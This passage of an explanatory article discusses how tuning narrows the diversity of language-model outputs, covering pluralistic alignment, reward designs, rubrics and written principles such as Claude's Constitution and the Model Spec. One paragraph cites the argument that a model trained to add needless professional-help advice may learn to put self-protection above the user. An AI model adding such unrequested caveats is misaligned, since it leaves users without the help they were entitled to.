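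Jain and colleagues then used the definitions as prompts. The model classifies the request, then writes several answers that differ in the specified way. When a question had only one correct answer, models given general prompts for diversity produced two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the new prompts, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave one answer. For designs, explanations, stories and advice, all five models tested gave more meaningfully different answers than with general prompts. The method depends on classifying requests correctly, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and the open-weight models about 50%.

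None of the eight kinds covers requests that a model should refuse. The model can word these refusals in different ways, but it should always refuse. Consistency is especially important here because people can ask again. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting them.

### When narrowing helps and when it does harm

Reliability is the best argument for narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Olmo's base model, solved 94% to 97% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K at least once in 16 attempts. Olmo's final Think model was right far more often than the base model, so training mainly made correct answers more frequent. This greatly benefits someone who asks only once. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, also accept that random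 variation is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model, as in customer support.

This argument doesn't extend to plots, because a story loses value when thousands of people publish the same one, whereas a correct solution is just as useful when everyone receives it. The narrowing also affects what people write themselves. Karouzos and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that writing with a tuned model made people's texts less varied in content, and Anderson and colleagues (2024), who found that people brainstorming with ChatGPT produced ideas more similar in meaning.

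On contested questions, one view may crowd out the rest. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for a perfect match. For the United States, tuning increased the distance for every model, from a range of 0.36–0.43 to 0.41–0.56. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, so even before tuning, the models were further from Americans than Japanese people were.

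However, a multiple-choice question forces the model to pick one option, so this result doesn't show whether the model would present several views if it could write freely.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent disagreement:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable views, usually in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A view counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
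- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from whichever perspective the user or developer specifies.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

Take the question "Should voting be compulsory?" and suppose that 60% of a country's adults say yes and 40% say no. The three kinds of pluralism require different outputs:

| Kind | What the model should write | How to measure success |
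|---|---|---|
| Overton | The case for and the case against, in every answer | Share of reasonable views included, and absence of unreasonable ones |
| Steerable | The case for when a user requests it, and the case against when a user requests that | Faithfulness to the requested view |
| Distributional | "Yes" in about 60 of 100 independent answers and "no" in about 40 | Divergence from the survey shares |

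A model that presents both sides every time always takes the same stance, so its collision probability by stance is 1. The population's is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. The collision ratio is therefore 1.92, which looks like severe narrowing, although the model does what Overton pluralism requires. A model that matches the survey has a ratio of 1, but each reader sees only one side of the debate.

Only distributional pluralism needs variety across samples, so a fall in that variety doesn't prove that a model has become one-sided. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) includes a test that could show whether it has, in which a language model labels each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Suppose a model starts with 60 "yes" and 40 "no" answers. Training could make them more alike by changing them all to "both", so that every reader sees both views, or by changing them all to "yes", so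 that one view disappears. Embedding distance, which fell by 78% for Olmo's Think line on questions about values, doesn't show which of these changes happened.

Current tuning may encourage Overton pluralism to some extent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that long conversational answers typically include a few perspectives. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which could teach a model to pick a side. Developers can also train models directly to present several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single small model, whereas an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed several community-specific models and another model to summarise their outputs.

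The first kind can create a false balance if the model presents every view as equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that current models struggle with this. With the second kind, steerable pluralism, the developer has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to produce a stereotype.

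### Would matching a population reproduce its prejudices?

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model often gives a common opinion even when it is harmful, and they suggest allowing only answers within a window of reasonableness. Suppose people can answer the voting question in their own words, and 45% say yes, 30% say no and 25% give a reply that rests on a false claim about an ethnic minority. Removing the last group and rescaling the rest gives 60% yes and 40% no.

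Developers could build this restriction into the reward. Kulkarni and colleagues tested a version of their method that gives each answer

$$c\,(1+\lambda d),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $d$ is the reward for approaching the target shares, and $\lambda$ is its weight. If $c$ instead recorded whether an answer was reasonable, an unreasonable one would earn nothing, however common it was among people. Kulkarni and colleagues call the formula a heuristic and tested it on mathematics and code, not opinions.

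The filter still requires someone to make the difficult decision about which views are "reasonable". Evidence, rather than the number of believers, should decide this for factual claims, but there is no such test for values. Even with a fair filter, a small group's view would seldom appear, including on questions that mainly affect that group. Overton pluralism is better here because every answer includes each reasonable view, regardless of how many people hold it.

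Matching also requires choosing a population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general chatbot should reproduce, and note that for many open-ended questions it isn't clear that data exist on how often people give each answer. The method suits narrower uses, such as testing a survey on simulated respondents before paying real ones. The simulated answers should then include people's errors and prejudices at their real rates, because the researcher wants to know what people would say. For an ordinary user who wants to know what the public thinks, a single answer that reports what share holds each view is more useful. Language models also report these shares more accurately than they draw answers in those proportions.

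### Four ways to state the target

Developers have to communicate what they want before they can train a model toward it. They can use example answers, preference scores, rubrics or written principles, and each conveys different information about what may vary between answers.

**Example answers.** A fair sample of people's answers shows how common each answer is, so it is the natural choice for distributional pluralism. But an example doesn't show which of its features matter. A story in which the lighthouse keeper drowns doesn't show whether the drowning is required. Examples from many people are also a poor guide to a model's character. If 70% of the writers admit their mistakes and 30% make excuses, a model that matches them perfectly will make excuses to 30% of users. Examples meant to teach a character need to express the same values in many situations and in different words.

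**Preference scores.** A single score can rank answers but can't express that several of them should coexist. Sorensen and colleagues propose keeping the raters' judgements separate and stating explicitly how to combine them. If $j_i$ is the score that rater $i$ gives an answer, one family of rules is

$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},\qquad \alpha\ge0,\ \alpha\ne1.$$

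A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the least satisfied raters. Suppose 70% of raters score a one-sided answer 0.9, the other 30% score it 0.1, and everyone scores a balanced answer 0.6. At $\alpha=0$ the rule is a plain average, and the one-sided answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60. At $\alpha=0.5$ the balanced answer wins by 0.60 to 0.58, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the one-sided answer's score approaches 0.1. The rule affects whose preferences prevail, but training still favours a single winner, so it can support a balanced answer to a contested question but not a range of stories.

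**Rubrics.** A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. One for the lighthouse story might require a keeper, a coherent plot and an ending. Stories A, B and C all pass and receive the same reward, so the optimum under a KL penalty keeps their starting proportions. Anything the rubric leaves out can vary. This advantage disappears if the criteria follow one reference answer too closely. For example, requiring the keeper to lose his sight would exclude A and C. Even with equal rewards, training can still make the most common story more common.

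Rubrics have done about as well as reward models on quality. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria. On five benchmarks, none of which measures variety, models trained this way averaged 28.3 at 3 billion parameters and 37.2 at 7 billion, compared with 28.8 and 37.3 for models trained with a reward model.

Jain and colleagues measured the variety of GPT-4o's answers by vocabulary and their quality with a reward model, and found that more variety came with much lower quality. The loss of quality was negligible when they instead used their own definitions of difference and a checklist for each prompt. If a checklist gives different good answers the same score, a reward based on it should push a model less towards any one of them. But the researchers changed both measures at once, so the checklist may not explain the smaller loss, and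 a checklist score from 1 to 5 can miss small differences. The evidence is also indirect, because they graded answers and did not train a model on the grades.

**Written principles.** Principles can specify what should stay constant and what the model should decide for itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. For most other matters, Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation.

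They also argue that training a narrow behaviour can change a model's character more broadly. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions. A model that follows this rule even when doing so doesn't help the user might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Training on a reference answer with an unnecessary disclaimer could have the same effect.

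Claude also has defaults that companies or users can change, which fall between the prohibitions and free judgement. On political topics, it should by default give balanced information and avoid volunteering its opinions, which is close to Overton pluralism. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints on request, which is steerable pluralism, and a company that runs debate practice can turn the balance off. Claude can do all of this without changing its own values between conversations. Askell and colleagues still want it to avoid encouraging a "homogenization of views", because a model that talks to so many people could influence society more than any individual.

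One way to judge a response is to imagine that 1,000 different people have sent the same message, and to treat the response as a policy for all of them. This exercise was suggested mainly for risky requests, but it also clarifies when variety matters. If people ask about a medicine, the best policy is to give all 1,000 the same facts. If they ask for a story about a lighthouse, giving everyone the single best plot would be a poor policy even if each reader liked it.

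OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). With fewer style rules, a model is freer to vary its wording, but it can still settle on one style.

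Principles are open to interpretation, so developers often add examples, but the examples can be too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example with one obvious answer also can't show how much good answers may differ.

Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always behave as theirs describes. To test whether training on principles preserves variety, researchers could sample a model repeatedly before and after such training. The model should refuse a dangerous request in every sample, but its stories should still differ in plot.

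### Choosing a remedy for each goal

| Remedy | What developers need to know | Goal it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on many people's answers | Whose answers to sample | Matching a population; a natural range of styles | Copies people's errors, or the habits of a few sources |
| Reward for target shares (MaD-RL) | The categories and the right share of each | Simulated surveys; a planned mix of outputs | Wrong targets; rare categories disappear |
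| Equal probability for all good answers (MARA) | A reliable quality threshold | Searching for rare solutions | Makes unusual answers too common and amplifies errors in the reward |
| Bonus for difference, with a quality check (DARLING, MoDA) | Which differences matter and what counts as good | Stories and ideas | Rewards superficial or irrelevant differences |
| Rubric | What every good answer must contain | Balanced accounts of contested questions; advice | Omits something important, or copies one reference |
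| Written principles | What is fixed and what is left to judgement | Values, character and safety limits | Vague or conflicting guidance; compliance is hard to check |
| Prompts for several answers | What kind of variety the request calls for | Brainstorming with a finished model | Gives everyone the same list |

For creative work, a bonus for difference combined with a quality check fits best, because developers don't need to know how often each plot should appear, though they do need to reward the right kind of difference. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced DARLING's general test of difference with their own definitions of it. The trained model gave more meaningfully different answers, and the method could also discourage variety where only one answer was correct. MoDA's role instructions also let developers ask for variety only where they want it. *Forty Shades of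 Blue* reports 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" when roles were used, compared with about 18 from the original model.

For contested questions, a rubric could list the reasonable views and reward each answer for covering them. Variety across samples would then matter little. Rewarding a model for giving each view in a target share of its answers makes sense only when the purpose is to imitate a particular population.

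Training a model's character calls for principles, supported by examples that apply the same values in different situations. Rewarding answers for differing from the other samples would be harmful here. If a user asks whether the model would lie to spare someone's feelings, and seven of eight sampled answers say no, the bonus favours the one that says yes. Developers who want a consistent character and varied stories therefore have to restrict the bonus to requests where the content should vary, or measure difference only in features such as plot and tone.
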